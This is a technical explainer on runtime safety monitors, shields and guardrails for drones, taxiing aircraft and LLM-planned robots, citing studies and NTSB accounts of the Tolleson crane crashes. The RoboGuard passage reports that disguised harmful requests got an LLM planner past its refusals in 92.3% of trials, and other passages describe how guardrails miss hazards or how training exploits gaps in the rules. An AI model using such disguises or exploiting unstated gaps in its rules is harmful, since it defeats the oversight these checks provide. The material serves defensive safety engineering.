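Zongo and Wei modelled the drones on the MK30, with a cruising speed of 20 m/s. Once a second, a trained network makes each drone speed up by about 2.6 m/s, slow down by the same amount or hold its speed. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counts as a near-collision. The network had been trained with exact positions, but in the tests they distorted each coordinate by up to 60 m and each speed by up to 2 m/s, with both limits multiplied by a degradation level between 0 and 1. They always chose the distortion that best concealed a conflict, so drones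 appeared farther apart than they were.

Both methods start by assuming some degradation level and moving each pair of drones towards each other by the matching error. At an assumed level of 0.7, each drone moves 42 m along each axis, which reduces the apparent distance along that axis by up to 84 m. From there they differ:

- The action filter predicts where each of the three commands would lead after one second. It sends the permitted command closest to the network's, using a hand-made barrier condition based on distance and closing speed.
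- The observation filter feeds the corrected positions and speeds to the network and sends whatever command the network then chooses.

Zongo and Wei ran 100 simulations for each setting. The action filter brought no measurable improvement. The observation filter, with an assumed level of 0.7, cut the average number of near-collisions per run from 0.24 to 0.02 and raised the average smallest distance from 250 to 375 m.

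| True degradation level | Near-collisions per run, no filter | With observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

With good positioning, near-collisions rose from 2 in 100 runs without the filter to 8 with it. If near-collisions are independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. But the increase is probably real, because an assumed level of 1.0 also led to more near-collisions than the unfiltered network had. Zongo and Wei attribute the increase to false alarms, which make the network respond to conflicts that don't exist. An assumed level of 0.1 was too low to help much once the true level reached 0.25, when there were almost as many near-collisions as without a filter.

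According to Zongo and Wei, the methods perform differently because the barrier condition looks only one second ahead, while the network has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, for example by slowing one drone early so that another can pass. An override partway through can spoil such a sequence. Two other results fit this explanation. When Zongo and Wei gave closing speed more weight in the barrier condition, the action filter did worse, and at the highest weight it did worse than no filter. The observation filter performed about equally well at every weight.

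They also point out that only the action filter can offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on the network, which a regulator may require. The observation filter is only as safe as the network's response to the corrected input. In this experiment, however, the action filter's guarantee can't have applied fully, because near-collisions occurred about as often as without the filter even though a permitted command almost always existed. This may be because the filter predicts the effect of one drone's command assuming the other drone will hold its speed, when both may be changing speed.

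The study has other limits. Zongo and Wei assume that every drone's heading is correct, and they acknowledge that false headings could defeat the filter. The action filter had only three commands available and its barrier function wasn't adapted to the network, so a better filter might have helped. They didn't measure how much the extra caution delays the drones, and they compared the two methods only with the unfiltered network. An operator would also have to choose the assumed level for each area. Zongo and Wei suggest 0.7 to 1.0 among tall buildings and 0.4 to 0.5 in suburbs.

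A geofence wrapper could combine the methods. If the position may be 10 m wrong, conventional software can give the network a boundary 10 m closer than estimated, while the wrapper still checks every command against the same worst-case error. The wrapper's proof covers any command, so changing the network's input can't weaken the proof. Zongo and Wei did not test this combination.

### When a network supplies the position

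In the running example, conventional software estimates the drone's position. Some systems use a neural network instead, so the wrapper's input is as unproved as the controller it checks. TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing supplied to researchers, steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it from each image, and how a handwritten controller uses these two numbers to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

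A monitor can't check this requirement with the network's own numbers. If the aircraft is 6 m off but the network reports 0.5 m, the check passes.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) reports that a similar taxiing network, tested in a flight simulator, performed satisfactorily only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Images from earlier in the morning were darker than those it had trained on, and by 3 pm the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports that TaxiNet's errors led to more violations near the runway's edges, where a monitor most needs a correct position.

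One remedy is a second estimate from other sensors. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design by the avionics company Collins Aerospace with three monitors that provide such estimates. The preferred monitor adds up the sideways velocity measured by satellite. If satellite signals are missing or too inaccurate, a conventional program looks for the centreline in the camera image. If neither works, an inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good position.

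The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s takes 30 seconds to produce a position error of 1.5 m, while a constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² takes only 7.7 seconds, because the position error then grows as ½ · 0.05 · t². The image program therefore also resets the satellite monitor's position from time to time.

The wrapper can command the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft avoids needless stops on a runway. In demonstrations, Cofer's team used networks deliberately trained on images from only part of the day, and the monitors intervened when these networks steered badly at other times of day.

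Another remedy is to check whether the network's output and the image are plausible. He et al. wrote such checks for R2U2, the temporal-logic monitor. One check requires the reported angle to stay between −10 and 10 degrees but ignores exceptions shorter than two seconds. Another permits at most three such exceptions in 20 seconds. A third raises an alarm if a large angle persists for more than ten seconds. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s and 10 degrees off course drifts 8.7 m sideways in ten seconds, so this alarm may keep it on the runway but can't enforce Boeing's 1.5 m limit.

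*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly models a guard that aborts taxiing after a set number of failed checks in a row. A higher number avoids needless aborts but leaves the aircraft relying on bad estimates for longer. None of these checks can catch a wrong estimate that is steady and plausible.

### Is the monitor simpler than the network?

A wrapper is useful only if engineers can verify it more easily than the network. Cofer lists this as a potential problem and asks whether such systems can meet that condition at all. The satellite monitor, which adds up velocities, is clearly simpler than TaxiNet, which has 24 layers according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). The monitor can be simpler because its task is easier. On a runway 45 m wide, the edge is 22.5 m from the centreline, so an estimate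 with a 3 m error can show that the aircraft is still on the runway, though not that it is within 1.5 m of the centreline.

The conventional image program is harder to verify, and it uses the same kind of input as the network, so fog or darkness could mislead both. The dirty-lens check by He and colleagues is more complicated still. Dirt in most parts of the image does little harm, but dirt near the horizon or the front wheel can cause the system to fail. The researchers use simulation to map the sensitive regions, and the monitor compares any dirt it detects with this map, which avoids many false alarms. But the map depends on how the network was trained, so engineers must remake it after each retraining. The wrapper then loses one of its main advantages, a proof that doesn't depend on the network.

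*GUARDIAN* (2026) also uses knowledge of the network, combining reachability analysis with software that computes how far a network's output can move when its input changes by at most a given amount. In one of its simulations, small deliberate changes to TaxiNet's input could make an aircraft without the safety filter break its safety limits. The approach bounds the error for input changes up to the chosen size, but a shadow across the runway may change the image far more than that.

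### Shields that track several possible states

The shields described earlier look up one state in a table. If the sensors leave several states possible, a shield can keep a list of them and allow only actions that are safe in every state on it. The shield in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) updates this list after each action. It finds every state that could follow from a state on the list, then removes those that don't fit the new sensor reading.

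In the earlier example of a drone on a line of cells, a drone at speed 1 may accelerate at distance 4 or more but not at distance 3. Suppose the distance reading can be off by one cell. If the reading is 4, the true distance could be 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks the acceleration because 3 is possible. But if the previous reading was 6 and the drone held its speed, it was at 5, 6 or 7 and has since moved one cell closer, to 4, 5 or 6. Only 4 and 5 fit both readings, so the shield can allow the acceleration.

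The drawback is the number of possible lists. With 20 distances and three speeds, the drone has 60 states, which can form about 10¹⁸ different lists. Carr and colleagues divided the problem into parts, such as the quarters of a map, and computed a smaller shield for each. This let them handle environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could.

A neural network that reads camera images seldom rules out any state completely, so a list of every possible state may be too long to allow any useful action. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, shorten the list with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes a network output a set of likely states instead of one. They run the taxiing network on images with known positions and find how long the list must be to include the true position in, say, 95% of cases.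 The shield then allows only actions that are safe for every position on the list. If no such action exists, they suggest ending autonomous control.

Even when the method works, a 95% guarantee means that at ten images per second, about 30 of the 600 images in a minute would produce a list without the true position. The guarantee also holds only if later images resemble the test images, and the aircraft's steering can make them differ. Suppose the network is right 99% of the time near the centreline and 80% near the edge. If 5% of the test images come from near the edge, its overall accuracy is 98%. If the controller then keeps the aircraft near the edge half the time, accuracy falls to 89.5%, although the network hasn't changed.

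*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this by estimating the error rates separately for each state. Like the robust shields described earlier, its shield uses a range for each rate, and it calculates how probable each state could be. The shield allows an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability for every combination of rates within the ranges.

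Suppose an aircraft has a 10% chance of being near the edge, and the network reports "centre". The network never reported "centre" in 20 test images taken near the edge, but a 95% interval allows an error rate of up to 16.8%. If the network always recognises the centre correctly, the probability that the aircraft is near the edge could be as high as 1.8%. A shield that requires a 99% probability of safety would block any action that is safe only at the centre. After 200 such test images without a mistake, the probability of being near the edge is at most 0.2%, and the shield allows the action.

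In their experiments on four simulated tasks, this approach and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version samples possible error rates but lacks the same guarantee. Both depend on the true error rates staying within the estimated ranges. If all the test images show a dry runway in daylight, the ranges may be wrong in rain, and more images from dry days won't correct them.

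## When the rules leave out a hazard

Overnight, a construction company puts up a crane on the example drone's route, and nobody adds it to the zone list. The next morning the drone flies at 15 m/s, parallel to the edge of the no-fly zone and 100 m from it. The monitor requires 38.3 m, so it correctly computes a margin of 61.7 m in every cycle until the drone hits the crane. If the crane had been on the list, the wrapper would have intervened about 2.6 seconds before the impact.

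Every premise of the safety theorem held during this flight, and the drone stayed out of the no-fly zone, as the theorem guarantees. A more accurate position estimate or a faster processor would not have changed the outcome.

### Two Amazon drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The times below come from the NTSB's accounts of the two flights, *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025).

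| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a job site 1.25 miles (2 km) from Amazon's depot |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane went up after the morning scan. The next scan was due around midday. The crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet (60 m), and the drones' planned height was about 200 feet.

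Amazon's spokesman told Reuters (2025) that an internal review had found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology. If so, both drones crashed while working as designed. The NTSB accounts give no probable cause and don't explain why neither drone detected the crane in flight.

Amazon added visual inspections for "moving obstructions such as cranes", although the FAA had called this crane stationary, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025). Both descriptions make sense because the crane stood still while the drones flew but had changed since the last scan.

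The second collision was easier to prevent than the first because the second drone left seven minutes after the first impact. A rule that grounds all other drones on a route when one stops reporting would have saved that drone, even if nobody knew about the crane.

### Four kinds of gap

How to close a gap in the rules depends on its cause, and sometimes the cause is that nobody has listed the hazard. *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an Amazon drone made a delivery to a garden near Detroit, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away and lost a propeller. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) describes the obstacle as power lines. Federal regulators are investigating. Official zone lists don't include the wires above private gardens, so a wrapper that checks only those lists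 can't keep the drone away from them.

The list at Tolleson was accurate at 06:58 but out of date an hour later. With scans five hours apart, an obstacle that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut this to 30 minutes. The crane was already at the site before the scan, so a crew that looked for machines able to reach the flight path, as well as obstacles already in it, might have flagged it.

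A rule can also restrict a proxy for the harm rather than the harm itself. A no-fly zone around a school protects the children only while they are at school. If they walk to a park outside the boundary, the drone may fly low over them and still detour around the empty school.

Other rules are based on a wrong assumption about how other aircraft behave. Suppose the wrapper treats every other aircraft as a stationary obstacle and starts braking 38.3 m away. If the other aircraft is a drone approaching at 15 m/s, the two collide about 1.3 seconds later, while the example drone is still braking. Zongo and Wei's action filter relied on a milder assumption, predicting that the other drone would hold its speed.

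### What training for speed does to the gaps

Training tends to push a network toward whatever behaviour the rules don't forbid. Suppose the network loses one point for each second of flight and the only rule concerns the no-fly zone. A detour around a playground adds 45 m, or three seconds, so a network that flies low over the playground scores three points more, and training favours it. The wrapper lets every command through because no rule covers the playground.

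The same applies to any other margin that takes time to keep and doesn't affect the score, such as the distance to walls and wires or the charge left at landing. Training pushes each of these towards its physical limit unless a rule or a penalty stops it sooner. This happens even when nothing rewards danger, as long as a flight 1 m from a wall scores the same as one 10 m away.

A new rule can make an unlisted hazard more dangerous. If a no-fly zone lies across the direct route, the shortest legal path runs along the zone's edge, and a network trained for speed will take that path on every flight. If there is a cable beside the edge, drones that used to pass it once in a thousand flights will now come within a few metres of it every time. Accident records from cautious human pilots can understate this danger because those pilots keep farther from the edge.

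### How much risk the rules leave

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that 100 crashes would occur in a million flights without a wrapper. The rules cover the hazards behind 80 of them and prevent 99% of those, which leaves 0.8. The other 20 crashes still happen, so 20.8% of the original risk remains:

remaining risk = 1 − coverage × effectiveness = 1 − 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.208

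| Change to the rules | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20.8% |
| The existing rules become perfect | 20.0% |
| New rules cover a further 10% of the risk but prevent only half of it | 15.8% |
| New rules cover a further 10% and work as well as the old ones | 10.9% |

Perfecting the existing rules removes 0.8 percentage points of the original risk. A new rule that covers 1% of that risk and works four times out of five removes as much. At this stage, an engineer's time is therefore better spent adding missing rules, even crude ones.

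The formula assumes that the network flies the same way with the rules as without them. If training for speed doubles the crashes from uncovered hazards, 40.8% of the original risk remains. Coverage is hard to estimate because some uncovered hazards are ones nobody has thought of. Each new rule may also conflict with an old one.

### Looking for hazards systematically

Hazard analysis means asking a fixed set of questions about every part of a task, so that the result depends less on which dangers come to mind. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) adapts such a method from two international standards, one for machinery and one for personal care robots. The machinery standard distinguishes a hazard, such as a crane, from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to it, and from the harm that may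 follow. A rule can prevent the harm by removing the hazard or by preventing exposure to it.

Their grid crosses three levels of analysis with four types of hazard. For a delivery drone it might look like this:

| | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The parcel falls | The camera films private gardens | The parcel's weight lengthens the braking distance | The parcel contains something dangerous |
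| Surroundings | A crane stands on the route | The drone hovers outside a bedroom | Tall buildings reflect satellite signals | The parcel blocks a fire exit |
| Recipient | A child reaches for a propeller | The noise frightens someone | The customer can't clear the landing spot | Someone trips over the parcel |

The crane appears only in the second row. An analysis of the task alone would miss it, and so would an analysis of the surroundings if nobody repeated it when the surroundings changed.

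SafeGate, the system that Obi and colleagues built around this grid, checks written commands to a robot. A large language model fills in the grid for each command, and a fixed program then matches each hazard to a human-written template for preventing it. The program rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and it prompts the user for any critical information that is missing. If the language model identifies a hazard that has no template, the command has to wait until somebody writes one. A missing template therefore stops a command only if the model identifies the hazard.

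In a test with 100 unsafe and 83 safe commands, SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 77 of the safe ones. GPT-4o, the language model used inside SafeGate, also accepted no unsafe commands when tested without the grid or the templates, but it accepted only 43 of the safe ones and returned clarification requests for the other 40. In this test, SafeGate therefore reduced needless clarification requests but did not catch more hazards than GPT-4o alone. SafeGate's developers also wrote the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

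### Repairing a shield's assumptions

A shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about its surroundings. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, let a program rewrite those assumptions when events contradict them. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for which a computer can find a shield much faster than for full LTL. Every GR(1) specification has the form

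assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system

As with the earlier shields, the guarantee lapses once an assumption turns out to be false.

Their example is a pump in a mine. One guarantee requires the pump to run when the water is high. Another requires it to stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together, because the pump would then have to be on and off at once. If both do occur, the program proceeds as follows:

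1. A checker notices the broken assumption and pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what the checker observed.
3. A second program tests whether a shield can still meet all the guarantees. If so, it computes the new shield.
4. If not, it works out how the environment could force a violation, and the learning program weakens the guarantees until a shield exists.

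The mine needs step 4, because no pump can satisfy both guarantees. One repair would let the pump stay off at high water while methane is present, which risks a flood. Another would run the pump despite the methane, which risks an explosion. Both repairs are logically consistent, so engineers should rank the guarantees in advance or have a person approve any repair that weakens one.

Georgescu and colleagues tested the method on the mine pump and on the Atari game Seaquest. Learning agents with the repairing shield earned nearly the best possible reward and complied fully with the logical rules. But a weakened rule is easier to obey, so compliance alone doesn't show that the system stayed safe.

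For the crane, the broken assumption would be that nothing outside the listed zones reaches the drone's height. The repair starts only after the checker observes a violation of that assumption. If a camera detects the crane early enough, the shield can adapt before the drone arrives. If the collision is the first sign, the repair comes too late for that drone but could protect other drones if the fleet shares its rules. The engineers must also have included a variable for such obstacles in the specification, because the program can rewrite only rules about things the specification can express.

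### Alarms learned from examples

Some dangers are easy to recognise afterwards but hard to express as a rule that a monitor can check in flight. Excessive stress in an airframe, for example, may take a long computation to find. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm learned from simulated flights already labelled safe or unsafe.

In their case study, a pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second, in an aircraft whose exact properties are unknown. A flight becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm should come at least 0.25 seconds earlier. They build it in four steps:

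1. They simulate flights with randomly chosen aircraft properties until 50 flights have become unsafe.
2. They fit a linear formula that predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three readings.
3. They score each predicted state by its squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one. A low score means that the state resembles the unsafe examples.
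4. They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, the statistical method that the previous section applied to camera images.

Suppose the alarm may miss at most 10% of dangerous flights. The program sets its threshold at the 46th lowest score among the 50 unsafe examples. A new dangerous flight's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions before, between and after those 50 scores. The alarm goes off if the score is at or below the threshold, which happens with a probability of at least 46/51, or 90.2%.

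By the same argument, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee with 50 unsafe examples is 1/51, or about 2%. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a thousand requires 999 unsafe examples, which are practical to collect only in simulation. The guarantee then holds only if the real aircraft behaves like one drawn at random from the simulated ones.

Feldman and colleagues trained ten such alarms and tested them on 500 simulated flights. The average miss rates stayed within the chosen limits. The method beat three simpler alarms but not a fourth, which predicted the sideways acceleration and used the written 0.5 g limit. The learned alarm therefore had no advantage where a written rule existed, and the team left the case without one to later work.

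The example drone would also need about 2.6 seconds of warning, ten times as much as in the study, and predictions that far ahead are less accurate. A learned alarm can't recognise a danger that was absent from its training examples. If no simulated flight contained a crane, the approach to one looks like any other safe flight.

### Rules that a language model writes on the spot

Language models are trained on text about cranes, wires and playgrounds, so they can name hazards that no engineer listed for a particular site. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which uses this knowledge in a wrapper for a wheeled robot whose plans come from a language model. The engineer writes only general rules, which in the main tests were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.

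The robot keeps a map of the places and objects it has detected. A second language model takes the map and the general rules as input and writes specific rules in temporal logic. If the map shows a person in region 21, it may write G ¬goto(region 21), which forbids the robot to drive there. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a hostile user can't use them to make it leave out a rule. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the specific rules and blocks any plan that breaks one.

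Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the robot always follows the specific rules, whatever plan it receives. They acknowledge that its safety depends on whether those rules match what the designer meant. The drone's theorem has the same limit, but a language model writes the robot's rules.

The tests used requests for harmful actions, many of them disguised to get past the planner's own refusals. With the most effective disguise, the unprotected planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of simulated trials. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could see the guardrail's internal state. RoboGuard still allowed all the safe tasks. On a real robot, none of the 35 disguised requests succeeded, though a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8%.

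The remaining failures came from rules that were missing or wrong. In some trials, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The model also has to reason step by step before it writes a rule. In one set of trials, unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when it had to answer without that reasoning.

Later tests were less favourable. On Obi and colleagues' benchmark, RoboGuard accepted 39 of the 100 unsafe commands and rejected 21 of the 83 safe ones. In a household simulator, it let through 28 of 30 hazardous tasks. Many of these were dangerous because information was missing, such as the contents of an unlabelled bottle meant for someone in the next room, or because the result would endanger somebody later. RoboGuard can only allow or block a plan, so it has no way to get the missing information. Obi and colleagues developed a competing system, and the 30 tasks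 included no safe ones, so a guardrail that refused everything would have had a perfect score. But the results suggest that a few general rules work much less well outside the situations they were written for. *RoboSafe* (2025) also reports that static safety rules are easy to bypass. One of its test tasks is to put a fork in a microwave and turn the microwave on, two ordinary actions that are dangerous together.

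Zheng and colleagues recommend using language models to propose missing assumptions but not to approve them. Other programs should check that each proposal is well formed, doesn't contradict itself, follows from a stated requirement and fits the system's observed behaviour. These checks can reject a bad assumption, but they can't detect one that the model never proposed.

A drone could use a language model only to propose new zones from camera images, such as a circle around a crane, and the existing monitor would enforce them with the usual 38.3 m margin. If the model can add zones but not remove them, its mistakes can't open a listed zone, although a false zone could still block the route or make the drone brake unnecessarily. The model should do most of this work before take-off, because a drone flying at 15 m/s travels 15 m during each second of computation. Ravichandran and colleagues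 warn that temporal logic may be unsuitable where a vehicle's dynamics are critical to safety, and a drone's stopping distance is such a case.

### Can a rule cover harm in general?

According to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), a robot that can do almost any task may need a guardrail with an equally broad understanding of safety. This conflicts with the reason engineers build a wrapper, which is that it is easier to check than the network.

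In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending safety proofs to AI systems in general. Their approach requires a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the model. The drone's wrapper has small versions of all three: the equations of motion, the no-fly zone and the safety theorem.

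Critics object that nobody can write the specification. "Never enter this polygon" is a complete rule, but "never harm anyone" has to cover the unlabelled bottle, the filmed garden and the parcel on the stairs. Any formula a computer can check will use proxies for some of these harms, and a capable AI trained to reach a goal will push against those proxies much as the fast drone pushes against its unstated limits. Obi and colleagues similarly argue that checking a robot's plan against stated constraints finds only what an engineer thought to check. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects instead to the model of the world, arguing that the most feared harms involve systems such as the human body, which are too complex to model and measure well enough for a proof.

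One reply is that a system with a narrow task needs only a narrow specification. A power grid controller, for example, can have limits on voltage and load without a definition of human welfare. With SafeGate, Obi and colleagues similarly decline to define safety in general and try to prevent only the hazards they can foresee. This reply is convincing for drones and power grids, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the approach covers a general-purpose AI.

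Another approach is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. In Tolleson, the rule could have been to fly only through air that somebody had surveyed within the past hour, and nobody would have had to think of cranes. At 09:49 the morning scan was almost three hours old, so both drones would have stayed on the ground. The drawback is that they would also have stayed there on every other morning when the survey was late. This drawback is greater for a general-purpose AI, because most useful actions, such as giving medical advice or writing software, are harmless in some circumstances and harmful in others, and nobody knows how to survey those circumstances in advance.

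## When rules conflict or the fallback does harm

Suppose the example drone is hovering 60 m above a busy road, 60 m outside the no-fly zone, when a faulty battery cell leaves it with 40 seconds of power. The only empty ground within reach is a field 90 m inside the zone, and a helicopter is crossing the route to it. The wrapper has four rules: stay out of the zone, keep 100 m away from other aircraft, land only on empty ground, and land before the battery runs out.

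No action obeys all four rules. The flight to the field takes 10 seconds at 15 m/s, ignoring acceleration and braking. Because of buildings on the way, the drone can't descend until it reaches the field, and the descent takes another 20 seconds at 3 m/s. If the drone leaves now, it will pass 60 m from the helicopter. If it first waits 15 seconds for the helicopter to clear the route, it needs 45 seconds in all, so it loses power 15 m above the field and hits the ground at 17 m/s. It could instead land on the road.

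| Choice | Too close to the helicopter by | Lands in traffic | Inside the zone by | Falls from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the field now | 40 m | no | 90 m | – |
| Wait, then fly to the field | – | no | 90 m | 15 m |
| Land on the road now | – | yes | – | – |

A shield can't select an action here, because its table allows none in this state. If the drone started in a winning state, it can be here only because the model was wrong, in this case about the battery. A probabilistic shield doesn't help either. It counts breaking any rule as the same failure, so all three choices have a risk of 100%.

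In a barrier filter, the optimisation has no solution. To leave 20 seconds for the descent, the drone must fly towards the field at an average of at least 7.5 m/s, but at the boundary the zone condition permits no speed in that direction. The command the filter then sends depends on how the programmer handled this error. Rahmadiansah's program, for example, sends the original controller's command.

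A simple switching wrapper checks its rules in order and uses the fallback for the first one that fails. The outcome therefore depends on the order of two lines of code, which nobody may have thought about. If the zone rule comes first, the drone hovers outside the boundary until the battery fails and then falls 60 m onto the road. If the battery rule comes first, the drone flies to the field at once, past the helicopter.

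### Ranking the rules

The simplest remedy is to rank the rules in a fixed order of importance. If no action obeys them all, the program drops the least important rule, then the next, until some action obeys the rest. But it ignores a dropped rule completely, so if it drops the zone rule, it treats a field 900 m inside the zone the same as one 90 m inside.

Another method is to measure each violation, multiply it by a weight and choose the action with the smallest total. Suppose each metre too close to the helicopter adds 1 point, each metre inside the zone 0.1, each metre of falling 3, and landing in traffic 1,000. Flying to the field scores 40 + 9 = 49 points, and waiting scores 9 + 45 = 54. The drone therefore flies past the helicopter to avoid being damaged. If the helicopter's weight is 2 instead of 1, the first total rises to 89 and the drone waits. The designer has to find weights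 that give acceptable results for every combination of violations, including ones nobody has considered.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) combine measurement with ranking. They developed the method for self-driving cars at nuTonomy, where they worked. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. For a collision with a person, the score could be the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so a car that can't avoid the collision still brakes as hard as it can. No outcome counts as infeasible, because the car has to do something even when every option is bad.

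A rulebook is a set of such rules with a ranking, though the ranking may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. When the ranking is complete, this means comparing the outcomes on the top rule and moving to the next rule only if they tie. Designers can also merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum.

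Two rankings of the drone's rules lead to different landings. Both put distance from the helicopter first, so the drone cannot fly to the field now.

- **People before the zone.** The second rule is to land on empty ground. This eliminates the road, so the drone waits, enters the zone and falls the last 15 m onto the field.
- **The zone before people.** The second rule is to stay out of the zone. This eliminates the field, so the drone lands in traffic.

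A designer might choose the second ranking because staying out of the zone is a legal requirement and the landing-site rule is only company policy. If the designer leaves these two rules unranked, neither landing is better than the other, and the flight software may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful for details that don't matter, and expect developers to add priorities until the ranking is complete.

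Their examples are about cars. If staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of obstacles, the car squeezes past an obstacle, but if the ranking is reversed, it crosses the lane line. In another example, the car must hit either an object in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. It hits the object if avoiding collisions that are its own fault ranks above avoiding collisions caused by others. Applied strictly, that ranking would also make the car's controller choose a fatal crash caused by someone else over a scratch that was the car's fault.

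All strict rankings have this weakness, because even a tiny violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If waiting left the drone 99 m from the helicopter instead of the required 100, the drone would go onto the road to avoid a shortfall of one metre. A position error of 3 m could account for that shortfall by itself. The score should therefore count a shortfall only once it exceeds the measurement error.

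Censi and colleagues show that, in general, adding a rule preserves all earlier preferences only if the new rule has the lowest priority. A rule that engineers add after an accident usually needs a high priority, so they have to check the old conflicts again.

### NASA's ranked monitors

NASA built a ranking into a wrapper called the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Mark Skoog, an EVAA developer who also worked on Auto GCAS, explains in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor for all hazards would become as hard to certify as the AI it supervises. EVAA therefore has a separate monitor for each hazard, such as the ground, other aircraft or a geofence. Hook and Skoog add in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that several simple monitors are easier to verify and more robust than a single complex monitor.

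Separate monitors can demand opposite manoeuvres, for example when one steers away from a mountain and the other away from an aircraft. EVAA resolves this in three steps:

1. Each monitor estimates the consequence if it does not get control.
2. It weights that consequence using a separate set of "rules of behavior".
3. A small program called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest result.

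The weights are separate from the program. A regulator, or whoever has authority over the area, can supply them, and they can change when the aircraft flies from open country into a city. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* reports that the team ranked human safety above property, and property above the mission. EVAA may sacrifice a drone to avoid an aircraft with people aboard.

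In the battery example, the monitor for other aircraft would take control first and hold the drone in place. Once the helicopter had passed, the landing monitor would take over, and the drone would fall the last 15 m onto the field. This matches the ranking that puts people before the zone, but the two methods can give different results because a rulebook compares whole flights and the Moral Compass compares present dangers. If the drone could reach a second field only by leaving within five seconds, a switch that always responds to the most serious danger might hold it in place too long.

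The first version of EVAA began flight tests in May 2017, on a course with a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog's slides, *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, list resolving conflicts between monitors among the results but give no success rate. The second version was to fly on a larger drone, but according to a later NASA account, the pandemic kept the team from completing those flights. In simulators, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones. The project's report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), states that EVAA also resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards. The evidence for the full set of monitors therefore comes from simulation and from the team that built them.

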